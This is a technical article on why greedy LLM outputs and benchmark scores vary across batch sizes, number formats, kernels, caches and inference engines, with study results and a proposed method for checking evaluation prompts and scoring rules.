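The order in which cores finish can change a kernel's result only if the kernel uses atomic adds, in which many cores add to the same memory location as soon as each is ready. According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass of a typical language model contains none. Kernels either keep each sum on one core or combine the partial sums in a fixed order, so the same batch always gives the same bits. Users still see variation because the batch size changes with the load on the server, which means other people's requests can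 affect a user's output. This account covers only the forward pass. LMDeploy's race between tied tokens, for instance, happens afterwards.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, which end with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later.

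With kernels designed so that batch size cannot affect the result, all 1,000 texts were identical. This fits the batch-size explanation, although the new kernels would also have removed any effect of thread order. The earlier test, in which a thousand repetitions of one matrix multiplication gave identical bits, is better evidence against random thread order. The Feynman test used one prompt and one model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

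### Comparing one request alone and in a batch

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) report a more controlled test in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran fixed texts through a model one at a time, repeated this, and then ran the same texts in a batch. The repeat run was a control, because if it had differed from the first, they couldn't have attributed the differences in the third run to batching. The repeat run never changed the model's top choice.

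Moving from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the top choice of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32. In another float16 run, all 62 changes occurred where the margin between the top two choices was below 0.05, although only 4.3% of positions had such a small margin.

Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the library used the same order of additions for all three. The effect also vanished for some text lengths. The table shows how often batching changed the margin at all, even slightly:

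| Length of text | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 384 tokens | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batch size doesn't affect this engine's results, because it does affect them for 256-token texts. These numbers apply to one model on one type of GPU. On Apple's GPUs, the same operations gave identical bits regardless of batch size, so the effect depends on how developers write the kernels.

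Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also measured whole replies. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of the model on GSM8K and had it answer 256 test questions, both alone and in batches of 32. The two replies differed for 53.8% of the questions. Batching changed the top choice of token at 197 of about 30,000 steps, or 0.65%, and the average reply had 119 tokens. If each token had an independent 0.65% chance of changing, about 54% of such replies would differ. The simple formula for matching replies therefore works well here, perhaps because the replies are short and similar in length.

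Training the model to prefer wider margins reduced the share of differing texts to 38.1%, but it also reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes happened at margins as large as before, with a median of 0.125, so the training made changes rarer without making any particular margin safe.

Verma got less stable results from a smaller test. He ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B in vLLM, alone and in several kinds of batch. In a batch of eight, the reply diverged from the single run's at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched. When he repeated the whole test five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same text in every batch. He therefore treats the original result only as proof that a batch can change a greedy reply.

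Verma also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference could in principle send a token to a different subnetwork. One such model, gpt-oss-20b, gave 3.8 distinct texts on average across five kinds of batch, compared with one for Qwen3-8B and two for Qwen3-14B, neither of which is a mixture of experts. But the models differ in many other ways, and Verma didn't record which subnetworks the tokens went through.

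### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested larger models on harder tasks. They used vLLM to run two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two ordinary models, all with seven or eight billion parameters. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition maths problems), MATH500 (500 maths problems) and three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

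They repeated everything in three number formats. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Average standard deviation of reply length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
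| MATH500 problems with more than one text | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |

The 9,000-token difference in length mentioned earlier and the 9% variation in accuracy reported in the paper's summary are both standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst runs is larger. In the six bfloat16 configurations with A100s, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, or 36.7% to 53.3%.

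Much of the contrast between AIME'24 and MATH500 comes from their size. Suppose every answer were an independent coin toss with a 46% chance of success, which was the model's average in those six runs. The standard deviation over 30 problems would be

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 30) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1 points.

If a model had an independent 87% chance of solving each of 500 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The measured standard deviations are 9.15 points on AIME and 1.04 points on the 500-problem set. Greedy decoding in bfloat16 therefore made the AIME score about as unpredictable as if the model had solved each problem at random, with a probability equal to its average success rate. The two ordinary models, which write much shorter replies, had standard deviations below two points on AIME.

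The last row of the table isn't comparable with the 53.8% from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. They compared two runs, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted a problem if any of 12 runs differed, and 12 runs make 66 pairs that could differ.

Yuan and colleagues compared these conditions by measuring how much the probability of the top token varied before the texts diverged. For the same model on AIME in bfloat16, the standard deviation was 0.42 percentage points at batch size 8 and 0.39 at batch size 32, and 0.42 on A100s and 0.38 on L40S GPUs. Using four GPUs instead of two usually increased the variation on L40S GPUs but had no consistent effect on A100s. Switching to float16 had a much larger effect, reducing the variation to about 0.07 points or less. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty likewise found that changes in the margin were about eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected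 because bfloat16 has three fewer mantissa bits.

Float32 made differences rare but did not remove them, and 24% of the hardest programming problems still had more than one text. Yuan and colleagues report that float32 also doubles memory use and inference time compared with bfloat16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores most weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to float32 just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full float32 but still runs all calculations in float32. With LayerCast, the AIME score was 43.3% in all six A100 configurations, the same as with float32.

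A repeatable score is not necessarily more representative. Yuan and colleagues ran the same model with random sampling, and its average over 64 runs was about 54% to 55% on AIME in every configuration and format. The decoding method may explain part of the gap to 43.3%, but a single greedy run on 30 problems is also a small sample.

Averaging over sampled runs made the number format less important. With 64 runs, the standard deviation across configurations was 0.37 points in bfloat16 and 0.74 in float32, so the more precise format did slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars where the budget allows, and float32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

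### Switching attention kernels and prefix caches

Batch size and GPU count often depend on the load or the available hardware, but an evaluator can usually choose the attention kernel. The FlashAttention and FlashInfer libraries compute the same attention formula with different kernels. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with each library on 256 GSM8K questions, using vLLM 0.11.0 and greedy decoding.

| Comparison | Prompts with different text |
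|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, output limit of 256 tokens | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, output limit of 512 tokens | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, output limit of 256 tokens | 39.1% |
| Mistral-7B, output limit of 256 tokens | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reruns with the same kernel | 0.86% |

Fewer than 1% of texts changed in the control reruns, which involved no switch, so the switch must account for nearly all of the other changes, at least for Qwen3-8B. The few changes in the reruns may have occurred because vLLM grouped the requests into slightly different batches. The output limit cut off many replies in the first comparison, but raising it did not reduce the differences.

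With the higher limit, accuracy was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions out of 256. Verma doesn't conclude that FlashInfer is better, because he measured this on one set of questions from one benchmark. He also didn't record the logits, so the test can't show which operation caused the first difference. A newer vLLM version could contain different kernels and give different percentages.

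His prefix-caching test, whose Qwen3-8B result appeared earlier, used vLLM 0.23 and three models, each on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions. Switching the cache on changed 34% to 47% of the texts, depending on the model. Leaving it off avoids these changes but can make queries much slower. In Verma's speed tests, caching didn't affect speed when identical prompts already ran in the same batch, but it cut the time per query by a factor of five to eight when 40 queries shared a beginning of about 3,000 tokens.

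In Verma's test, switching on the cache may also have changed how vLLM scheduled the requests, so batching may have caused part of the effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) avoids this problem by sending llama.cpp one request at a time, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. Replies that reused cached results still differed from recomputed ones in a large share of cases, so caching alone can change a reply.

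Repeated runs with the cache on also differed from each other if the server kept its cache between runs. Most of this variation came from a second cache for whole prompts, which llama.cpp switches on by default. Restoring the cache to the same state before each run eliminated the variation. An evaluator who runs a test twice without restarting the server may therefore get different texts. The order of the questions may also matter, because earlier questions determine what is in the cache.

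Even the ordinary KV cache within a single reply can change the output. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compares normal float16 generation, which uses the cache, with a version that recomputes everything at each step. Their outputs diverged under greedy decoding and under two kinds of random sampling, although both used the same random seed at every step.

### Which answers changed

For an evaluation, the next question is whether the new text is still correct. Verma scored every GSM8K question with the cache off and on, then sorted the questions into four groups:

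| Cache off | Cache on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No loss, though the wording may differ |
| Right | Wrong | The switch cost a correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | The switch gained a correct answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | No gain, though the wording may differ |

The change in accuracy depends only on the two middle groups. It equals the number of gained answers minus the number of lost ones, divided by the number of questions. Verma's five sets contain 1,000 questions in total, so his percentages convert directly into counts:

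| Model | Different text | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 469 | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 433 | 20 | 29 | +9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 339 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

When the text changed, its correctness also changed in only about 6% of cases for the two Qwen models and 11% for Llama. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for all three models.

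The counts also depend on how many answers were right to begin with, because only a right answer can become wrong. Qwen3.5-9B had poor accuracy with the prompt in an initial version of this test, so it may have lost few answers partly because it had fewer right ones to lose. If it had started with 400 right answers, losing 11 would be a 2.8% loss, compared with 1.2% for 900.

GSM8K questions need only a few steps of arithmetic and have one short answer, so many different texts lead to the same number. The wide spread on AIME'24 is a reason not to apply Verma's counts to long reasoning tasks. Verma didn't publish the raw outputs, so other researchers can't check whether the lost answers have something in common, such as unusually long solutions.

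Verma made this paired comparison only for prefix caching. For the switch from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, he reports the two accuracies but not which answers changed. The net gain of six could mean that six answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or that 16 became right and ten became wrong.

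## Experiments that change only the inference engine

Moving a model to another engine changes its kernels, caching and batching at once, along with the defaults for any settings the request doesn't specify. Pape and colleagues tried to hold everything except the engine constant. Most of the largest score gaps they found come from defaults that a user can correct. Smaller gaps remain once those are corrected, but on short benchmarks they are hard to distinguish from chance.

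### Five engines and one reference

The researchers ran vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, with Hugging Face transformers as the reference. They loaded all weights in float16, used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so other requests couldn't affect the results.

Three of their models answer directly: Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other two, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B, first write out a long chain of reasoning and could use up to 32,768 tokens. Besides GSM8K and GPQA, the benchmarks were LiveCodeBench and SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest score, in points, with the reference included:

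| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

Only three of the 20 gaps exceed six points, and Ollama had the lowest score in all three. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model scored 61.87% on Ollama, 73.54% on LMDeploy and between 78.2% and 78.5% on every other engine.

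Each configuration ran 12 times with different random seeds. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, and most engines got the same score every time except on SimpleQA. Scores on that benchmark varied slightly on every engine, probably because another language model graded the answers. vLLM's scores also varied on other benchmarks. Its GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.56 points across the 12 runs, which is large compared with the 3.45-point gap between engines.

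The order of the models rarely changed from one engine to another, but each ranking compared models running on the same engine. Researchers who compare their own results with published scores often mix engines without knowing it. On transformers, Llama 3.1 8B beats the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 84.23% to 78.47%. Llama scores only 74.30% on Ollama, so it would appear to be the weaker model if that score were compared with DeepSeek's score on transformers.

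### Changes in individual answers

Pape and colleagues also counted how often an engine's final answer differed from the reference's, whether or not either was correct. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the answers differed on 361 of 1,319 GSM8K questions (27.37%). Ollama produced 219 fewer correct answers than the reference. The other 142 changes cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

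On GPQA, Llama 3.1 on Ollama diverged from the reference as early as the 12th output token. Reasoning models generally diverged earlier than the others when the researchers divided the position of the first different token by the length of the longer reply. This is partly because reasoning models write longer replies. A difference at token 100 counts as 0.5 if the longer reply has 200 tokens, but 0.01 if it has 10,000.

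Before the replies diverged, most engines gave the top token a probability that was typically within about 1% of the reference value. The researchers traced the calculations layer by layer and found no single faulty layer. Small differences accumulated throughout the model.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 on the same hardware in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Whether a token changed depended mainly on how large the margin between the top two candidates was relative to the error's effect on that margin. The error accumulated over 22 layers did not distinguish steps where the token changed from steps where it didn't. Because bfloat16 rounds more coarsely, the float16 runs by Pape and colleagues may understate the effects in bfloat16.

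Changes in individual answers matter more when the answers are dangerous. On JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to comply with harmful requests, the DeepSeek model's rate ranged from 42.9% on Ollama to 51.8% on vLLM. Excluding Ollama narrows the gap from 8.9 points to 4.7. Llama 3.1 8B complied 2% of the time on every engine. Ollama's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the DeepSeek model is safer there, because the defaults that damage its maths may also make its harmful answers less coherent.

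### Two defaults behind the largest gaps

The beginning-of-sequence token marks the start of a text. The chat templates of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek model already contain one, so the extra token from Ollama meant that these models received two. LMDeploy also added one, but only for the DeepSeek model. The second harmful default was Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1. Pape and colleagues corrected these defaults one at a time and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

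| Correction | Llama, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama, GPQA | DeepSeek, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama without the extra token | +8.34 | +7.35 | +4.55 | +2.02 |
| Ollama without the penalty | +1.67 | +11.67 | +2.02 | +1.52 |
| LMDeploy without the extra token | – | +4.70 | – | 0 |

Removing one token raised LMDeploy's GSM8K score for the DeepSeek model to 78.24%, exactly the score on llama.cpp and SGLang.

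The penalty changes logits much more than rounding does. In the usual implementation, the engine divides a positive logit by the penalty if the token has already appeared. Suppose a reply to the question about Janet's ducks has already stated that she sells 9 eggs, and the next token should be "9" again so that it can be multiplied by 2. If "9" has a logit of 22 and "8" has 20.5, the penalty reduces "9" to 20. If "8" has not appeared yet, its logit stays at 20.5, which is now the higher of the two. The change of 2 in the logit for "9" is 128 times the distance between neighbouring float16 values in that range.

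Switching off the penalty left Qwen3 4B's GSM8K and GPQA scores unchanged, although some individual answers changed. Its template also doesn't use a beginning-of-sequence token, which helps explain why its GSM8K scores were so close on all engines.

Pape and colleagues don't report a run that corrects both of Ollama's defaults. For Llama on GSM8K, adding the two improvements gives 84.31%, close to the reference's 84.23%. For the DeepSeek model, the sum is 80.89%, well above the reference's 78.47%. The two effects probably overlap, so the corrected score is uncertain.

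The penalty arguably isn't a property of the engine, since the researchers could have set it to 1.0 in every request. If so, much of the 16.6-point gap comes from an incomplete evaluation specification. This argument doesn't apply to the extra token, which Ollama added even in raw mode.

### What remains after aligning the defaults

A rough estimate of the remaining gap leaves out Ollama and uses LMDeploy's corrected scores for the DeepSeek model:

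| Model | GSM8K, as measured | GSM8K, aligned | GPQA, as measured | GPQA, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 0.68 | 3.54 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.07 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 0.23 | 8.59 | 4.55 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 3.45 | 3.45 |

Alignment reduces every GSM8K gap to less than 0.7 points, but the GPQA gaps remain between 2.5 and 5.3 points.

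To find numerical causes, the researchers changed one feature at a time within an engine, using Llama, the DeepSeek model and Qwen3 4B. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change within one engine | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching off | −1.06 to +0.46 | −1.01 to +3.54 |
| CUDA graphs off | 0 to +0.15 | −1.52 to +1.52 |
| PyTorch's tie-breaking rule in LMDeploy | −0.45 to +0.06 | −3.54 to 0 |

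Caching affects the results here because it regroups sums, as in the earlier experiments. The score changes have no consistent direction, and some answers changed even where the score stayed the same. The researchers also name accumulation precision as a cause but did not test it separately.

The tie-breaking change also removes the only reversal in the models' ranking, where the DeepSeek model led Qwen3 4B by one question on GPQA. With PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model scored 32.32% and Qwen3 4B scored 34.85%. The race between parallel computations may be less random than it sounds, because LMDeploy's GPQA score for the DeepSeek model was the same in all 12 original runs.

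### How much a 198-question test can show

Changing a single option within one engine moved GPQA scores by up to 3.5 points, almost as much as changing the engine did. Each GPQA question is worth about half a point. Suppose that two engines are equally good but that 40 questions are right on one and wrong on the other. If each of these is equally likely to favour either engine, the net difference has a standard deviation of

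√40 ≈ 6.3 questions, or 3.2 points.

With five such engines, the highest score would typically be about five points above the lowest. Random changes in individual answers could therefore explain the aligned GPQA gaps, which don't show that any engine is better. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the same 40 changes would give a standard deviation of only 0.5 points.

Llama's GPQA results are even less informative. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average, and Llama scored between 22.2% and 25.8%. The 4.55 points it gained without the extra token are nine questions and could easily be due to chance. LiveCodeBench is also small, since its scores mostly differ by multiples of about 0.57 points, which implies 175 problems. Its largest gap, 5.71 points, is therefore ten problems.

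The research group Epoch AI saw similar noise in another model, gpt-oss. The group's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average GPQA scores between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures. These differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one implementation varied by about as much.

Pape and colleagues argue that numerical drift can shift scores by more than the fractions of a percentage point by which papers often claim a new best result, and their GSM8K results support this. But a score of 84% on 1,319 questions has a standard error of about one point from the choice of questions alone, so such small leads would be weak evidence even if everyone used the same engine.

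### Robustness checks, greedy decoding and the reference

The researchers repeated the GSM8K test under three other conditions: another type of GPU, batches of four where the engine supported them, and random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The DeepSeek model's gap between engines stayed between 16.3 and 17.2 points. Ollama had the lowest score and LMDeploy the second lowest in all three tests. Without those two engines, the gap is 0.9 points on the other GPU, 0.4 with batching and 1.6 with sampling. These checks show that the effects of bad defaults persist across conditions, but they give little evidence about whether the smaller numerical differences do.

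Greedy decoding removes the noise of random sampling, but it leaves only one reply to each question on each engine. Twelve identical runs provide no more information than one, so a reported standard deviation of zero doesn't mean that the score measures the model's ability precisely. A harmless change in rounding could produce a different reply and a different score, as Yuan and colleagues found on AIME.

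Pape and colleagues also note that greedy decoding sometimes made reasoning models repeat themselves. This may partly explain why the DeepSeek model's replies on GPQA were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on transformers. A repetition penalty discourages loops, so more replies may have got stuck in them on transformers.

Transformers is the reference by convention, and its results aren't necessarily the most accurate. An engine with 32-bit intermediate sums may be closer to exact arithmetic and still disagree with transformers more often. For Qwen3 30B on GPQA, transformers and Ollama both scored 45.45%, while the other four engines scored between 40.15% and 42.42%. Comparing each engine only with transformers also doesn't show how often the other engines agree with each other. Two engines that each differ from transformers on 10% of questions could differ from each other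 on anywhere from 0% to 20%.

### A follow-up with larger test sets

The closest thing to a replication is *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, August 2026), which compared transformers with vLLM, Ollama and two software layers built on top of transformers. Its three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but most of its six benchmarks were far larger than GPQA, including one with 14,042 questions and another with 58,492.

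The table shows the average difference, in points, from transformers under greedy decoding. The number in brackets is how many of 11 measures differed significantly in a test that compared the same items on both engines.

| Model | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.9 (6) | 0.1 (0) | 5.5 (9) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2 (2) | 0.0 (0) | 1.0 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.9 (8) | 2.5 (10) | 1.1 (7) |

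LangChain, one of the added layers, uses the same weights and kernels as transformers, and the researchers attribute its differences to how it handles prompts. For Llama, using LangChain changed scores almost as much as moving to Ollama did. vLLM has different kernels but matched transformers almost exactly for two of the three models. Replies were at most 256 tokens long, so they had less room to diverge than long reasoning does.

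The repetition penalty is a more likely cause of vLLM's different scores on Qwen2.5 than its kernels, which Masoudian and colleagues blame. They report that transformers takes a default penalty of 1.1 for Qwen2.5 from the model's configuration file, while the vLLM version they used ignores that file and applies 1.0. The settings they list as fixed for greedy decoding are the temperature, seed and output limit, but not the penalty, which transformers applies even under greedy decoding. The scores agreed for Llama and Gemma, where both engines default to 1.0. When the researchers set the penalty to 1.1 on every engine, the average difference for Qwen2.5 on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points, even though they had also switched on random sampling.

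This also affects their main estimate, that the engine alone accounts for about 39% of the variance between engines that a user sees with default settings. They divided the variance under greedy decoding by the variance under each engine's defaults. If the greedy runs still used different penalties, part of that 39% comes from the default settings.

Ollama's default penalty has stayed at 1.1 across many releases, from version 0.13.5, which Pape and colleagues tested, to version 0.31.1, where Masoudian and colleagues found the same value. The engines also had different default output limits, with 16 tokens in vLLM, 20 in transformers and no limit in Ollama.

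Some defaults can prevent the model from running at all. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent several engines requests that let a model call tools, such as a program for reading files. Ollama rejected these requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3, but llama.cpp, running the same weights, accepted them. The harness recorded Ollama's rejections as ordinary replies without a tool call, so a simple analysis would have scored both models at 0%.

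### Larger models

There is less evidence on larger models. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) includes a check that ran four models of 8 to 36 billion parameters on identical token IDs in transformers and vLLM. Two of the four measured effects agreed within 0.7 points, and the other two differed by 3 to 4 points.

Beyond that size, the available comparisons are mostly between hosted services, which differ in more than their engines. *Token Arena* (2026) covers 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B. Their accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap the paper attributes to services running the model in an 8-bit format.

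Epoch AI used GPQA to compare providers of several large open models, including Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and found differences between providers for every model. Many of the errors were unrelated to arithmetic. Some providers returned rate-limit errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this test. Others cut replies short or had lower output limits than advertised. One provider did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

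Routing services can send requests for the same model to different providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used one to classify sentences from British party manifestos. They conclude that open weights and a temperature of zero are not enough to make such classifications reproducible. None of these comparisons isolates the engine, so it is unclear how large the aligned gaps would be for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

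### How often papers name their engine

A reader can only check for these problems if a paper identifies the engine. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025 and used a language model to find those whose authors had run open models themselves. That left 9,018 papers, which their counts divide as follows:

| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
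|---|---|---|
| Code with a file listing the required software | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code without such a file | 1,778 | 20% |
| No usable code, but the text names the engine | 1,000 | 11% |
| No usable code and no named engine | 1,717 | 19% |
| Code on a site that the survey did not check | 663 | 7% |

The "No usable code" category includes 460 papers whose repositories were deleted, empty or without source code. Of all papers without usable code, 37% named the engine, most often transformers.

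The researchers conclude that papers rarely report the engine. They give figures for how often the text names an engine, but only for papers without usable code, so their numbers don't fully establish that conclusion. Many of the other papers may reveal the engine in a software list, though such lists don't always give exact versions. The language model also made some mistakes, since the researchers checked 50 papers at each of three stages and agreed with it on 88% of decisions about relevance, 96% about code and 94% about engines.

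Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the complete software environment, or at least the engine and its version. A reader who knew the version could look up Ollama's default penalty, but couldn't tell whether the evaluators had changed it.

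## Comparing prompts, settings, tool calls and scoring rules exactly

Ollama's two harmful defaults, the extra start token and the repetition penalty, were unrelated to rounding. Anyone could have found both by inspecting the token IDs and settings that reached the model, before scoring any answers.

This part of an evaluation closely resembles compilation. The evaluation specification is the source program, and the request an engine processes is its compiled form. Translation validation then means checking each request against the specification.

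### One definition for many engines

A test specification in lm-evaluation-harness is a short text file, and contributors are asked to raise the version number after any breaking change. The file doesn't name an engine. The user picks one when starting the run, so moving a test from transformers to vLLM can take as little as changing one word in a command.

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that develops the harness, warns in *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) that vLLM "occasionally differs in output from Huggingface". The group treats Hugging Face transformers as the reference implementation and provides a script for checking vLLM's results against it.

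Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), separates the test from the engine in a similar way. An evaluation consists of a dataset, a solver that calls the model, and a scorer, and the user names the model and engine in the command. In its sections on transformers and vLLM, UK AISI's *Model Providers* compares the two on speed and doesn't name either as the reference.

Each harness has to translate the specification for every engine. For example, the GSM8K specification in the lm-evaluation-harness tutorial turns sampling off with a true-or-false switch. vLLM has no such switch, so the harness must send a temperature of zero instead. If it sent nothing, vLLM would use its default of 1.0 and sample at random. Several documented cases show how a translation can change the test:

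- Two entries from May 2024 in EleutherAI's *Pull requests*, a list of proposed changes to the harness, concern vLLM. One fixes a bug in which vLLM runs did not respect the temperature the user had set. The other forces a start token for Gemma models.
- According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the option that applies a chat template also removes the space before the answer and turns solved examples into earlier turns of a conversation.
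- Inspect's option to bypass the chat template works only if Inspect starts the vLLM server itself. If the server is already running, the same command leaves the template on.
- Inspect keeps one vLLM server entry per model name. If an evaluator lists the same model at two addresses, to compare two versions of vLLM for instance, both sets of requests go to the first address. The versions would seem to agree perfectly.

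### The check, step by step

A validator for evaluations would need the specification, a record of every request as each engine processed it, and a set of saved replies. For each test item, it would take these steps:

1. Build the prompt from the specification, tokenize it, and compare the IDs with those each engine received, position by position.
2. Compare the sampling settings in effect, including defaults that the engine filled in.
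3. Compare the stop strings, end-of-text tokens and output limit.
4. Compare the names, descriptions and parameters of any tools the model may call, and the parser that recognises a tool call in its reply.
5. Sort the responses into finished, cut off, refused and failed. Refusals by the server and failed requests are not answers from the model, so they don't go to the scorer.
6. Run the parser and scorer from both set-ups on the same saved replies, and compare the extracted answers and scores.

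Let P(i) be the token IDs that the specification defines for item i, and let A and B be the two engines. The prompts pass if, for every item,

P_A(i) = P_B(i) = P(i).

Comparing only A with B would miss a mistake that both engines make. The scoring rules pass if, for every item i and every saved reply x to it,

score_A(i, x) = score_B(i, x).

Two runs can score outputs differently even when they use the same harness, so the comparison needs to include scoring rules. For example, lm-evaluation-harness can strip a model's chain of reasoning before scoring, and the user sets that option separately for each engine.

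The validator should remove settings that have no effect, then require the rest to be equal. Under greedy decoding, for example, it should ignore the random seed but compare the repetition penalty, which can still change the output.

The main practical difficulty is getting the records. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes a pipeline in which the harness sends an engine text or chat messages with generation settings and gets text back, so the harness's log may lack the token IDs. An evaluator who controls the engine can log the IDs in the engine or send IDs instead of text. Inspect can pass IDs to vLLM, which uses them unchanged.

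### Why the comparison can be exact

Token IDs are whole numbers, and stop strings and tool descriptions are text. None of them involves rounding, so the validator can require exact equality.

There are also few enough cases to check one by one, unlike the possible inputs to most compiled programs. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and the specification determines one prompt for each. Even if every prompt had 1,000 tokens, the validator would compare only about 1.3 million pairs of whole numbers, which takes a computer well under a second. If every prompt matches, the check proves that the engine's prompts follow the specification for that test.

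Scoring rules are harder to cover because they must handle any text a model might write, but only the replies from the two runs affect the two scores. Two runs of GSM8K produce 2,638 replies. If both scorers give every reply the same grade, the scoring rules did not cause any difference between those runs. A later run will produce new replies and need a new check. The scorers also have to be ordinary code, because a language model grader, as in SimpleQA Verified, can give the same text different grades.

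In tests where the model acts over several turns, each prompt contains the model's earlier replies, so the prompts are not a fixed list. An evaluator can replay recorded conversations through both engines and compare the prompts they build at each turn, but this covers only the recorded conversations. Tokenization can also make the prompts differ. A model might write "18" as the two tokens "1" and "8", while the tokenizer turns the text "18" into one token. An engine that converts the reply to text and back would then give the model a different history from an engine that keeps the original token IDs. UK AISI recommends sending token IDs directly where this matters.

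### A start token that appears twice

A prompt usually ends up with a duplicate start token because the chat template writes one into the text and the tokenizer then adds another by default. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that such duplicates hurt performance and recommends either applying the template and tokenizing in one call or configuring the tokenizer not to add special tokens.

kz919, a user on Hugging Face's forum, posted the IDs that this mistake produced for a Llama 3.2 model. Suppose that engine A tokenizes the prompt correctly and engine B makes the same mistake as in the post:

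| Position | Specification | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128000 (start of text) | 128000 | 128000 |
| 2 | 128006 (start of a header) | 128006 | 128000 |
| 3 | 882 ("user") | 882 | 128006 |
| 4 | 128007 (end of the header) | 128007 | 882 |
| Length of prompt | 28 | 28 | 29 |

Engine B fails at position 2. Comparing the text the harness sent would not reveal this, because both engines received the same string and B added the token afterwards. Comparing final scores might show that something was wrong, but not what.

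The check also makes it unnecessary to settle whether the token matters, because the prompt is wrong either way. A reply to the forum post suggested that the token had little effect on quality, but in Pape and colleagues' tests it clearly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score. The effect depends on the model and the test.

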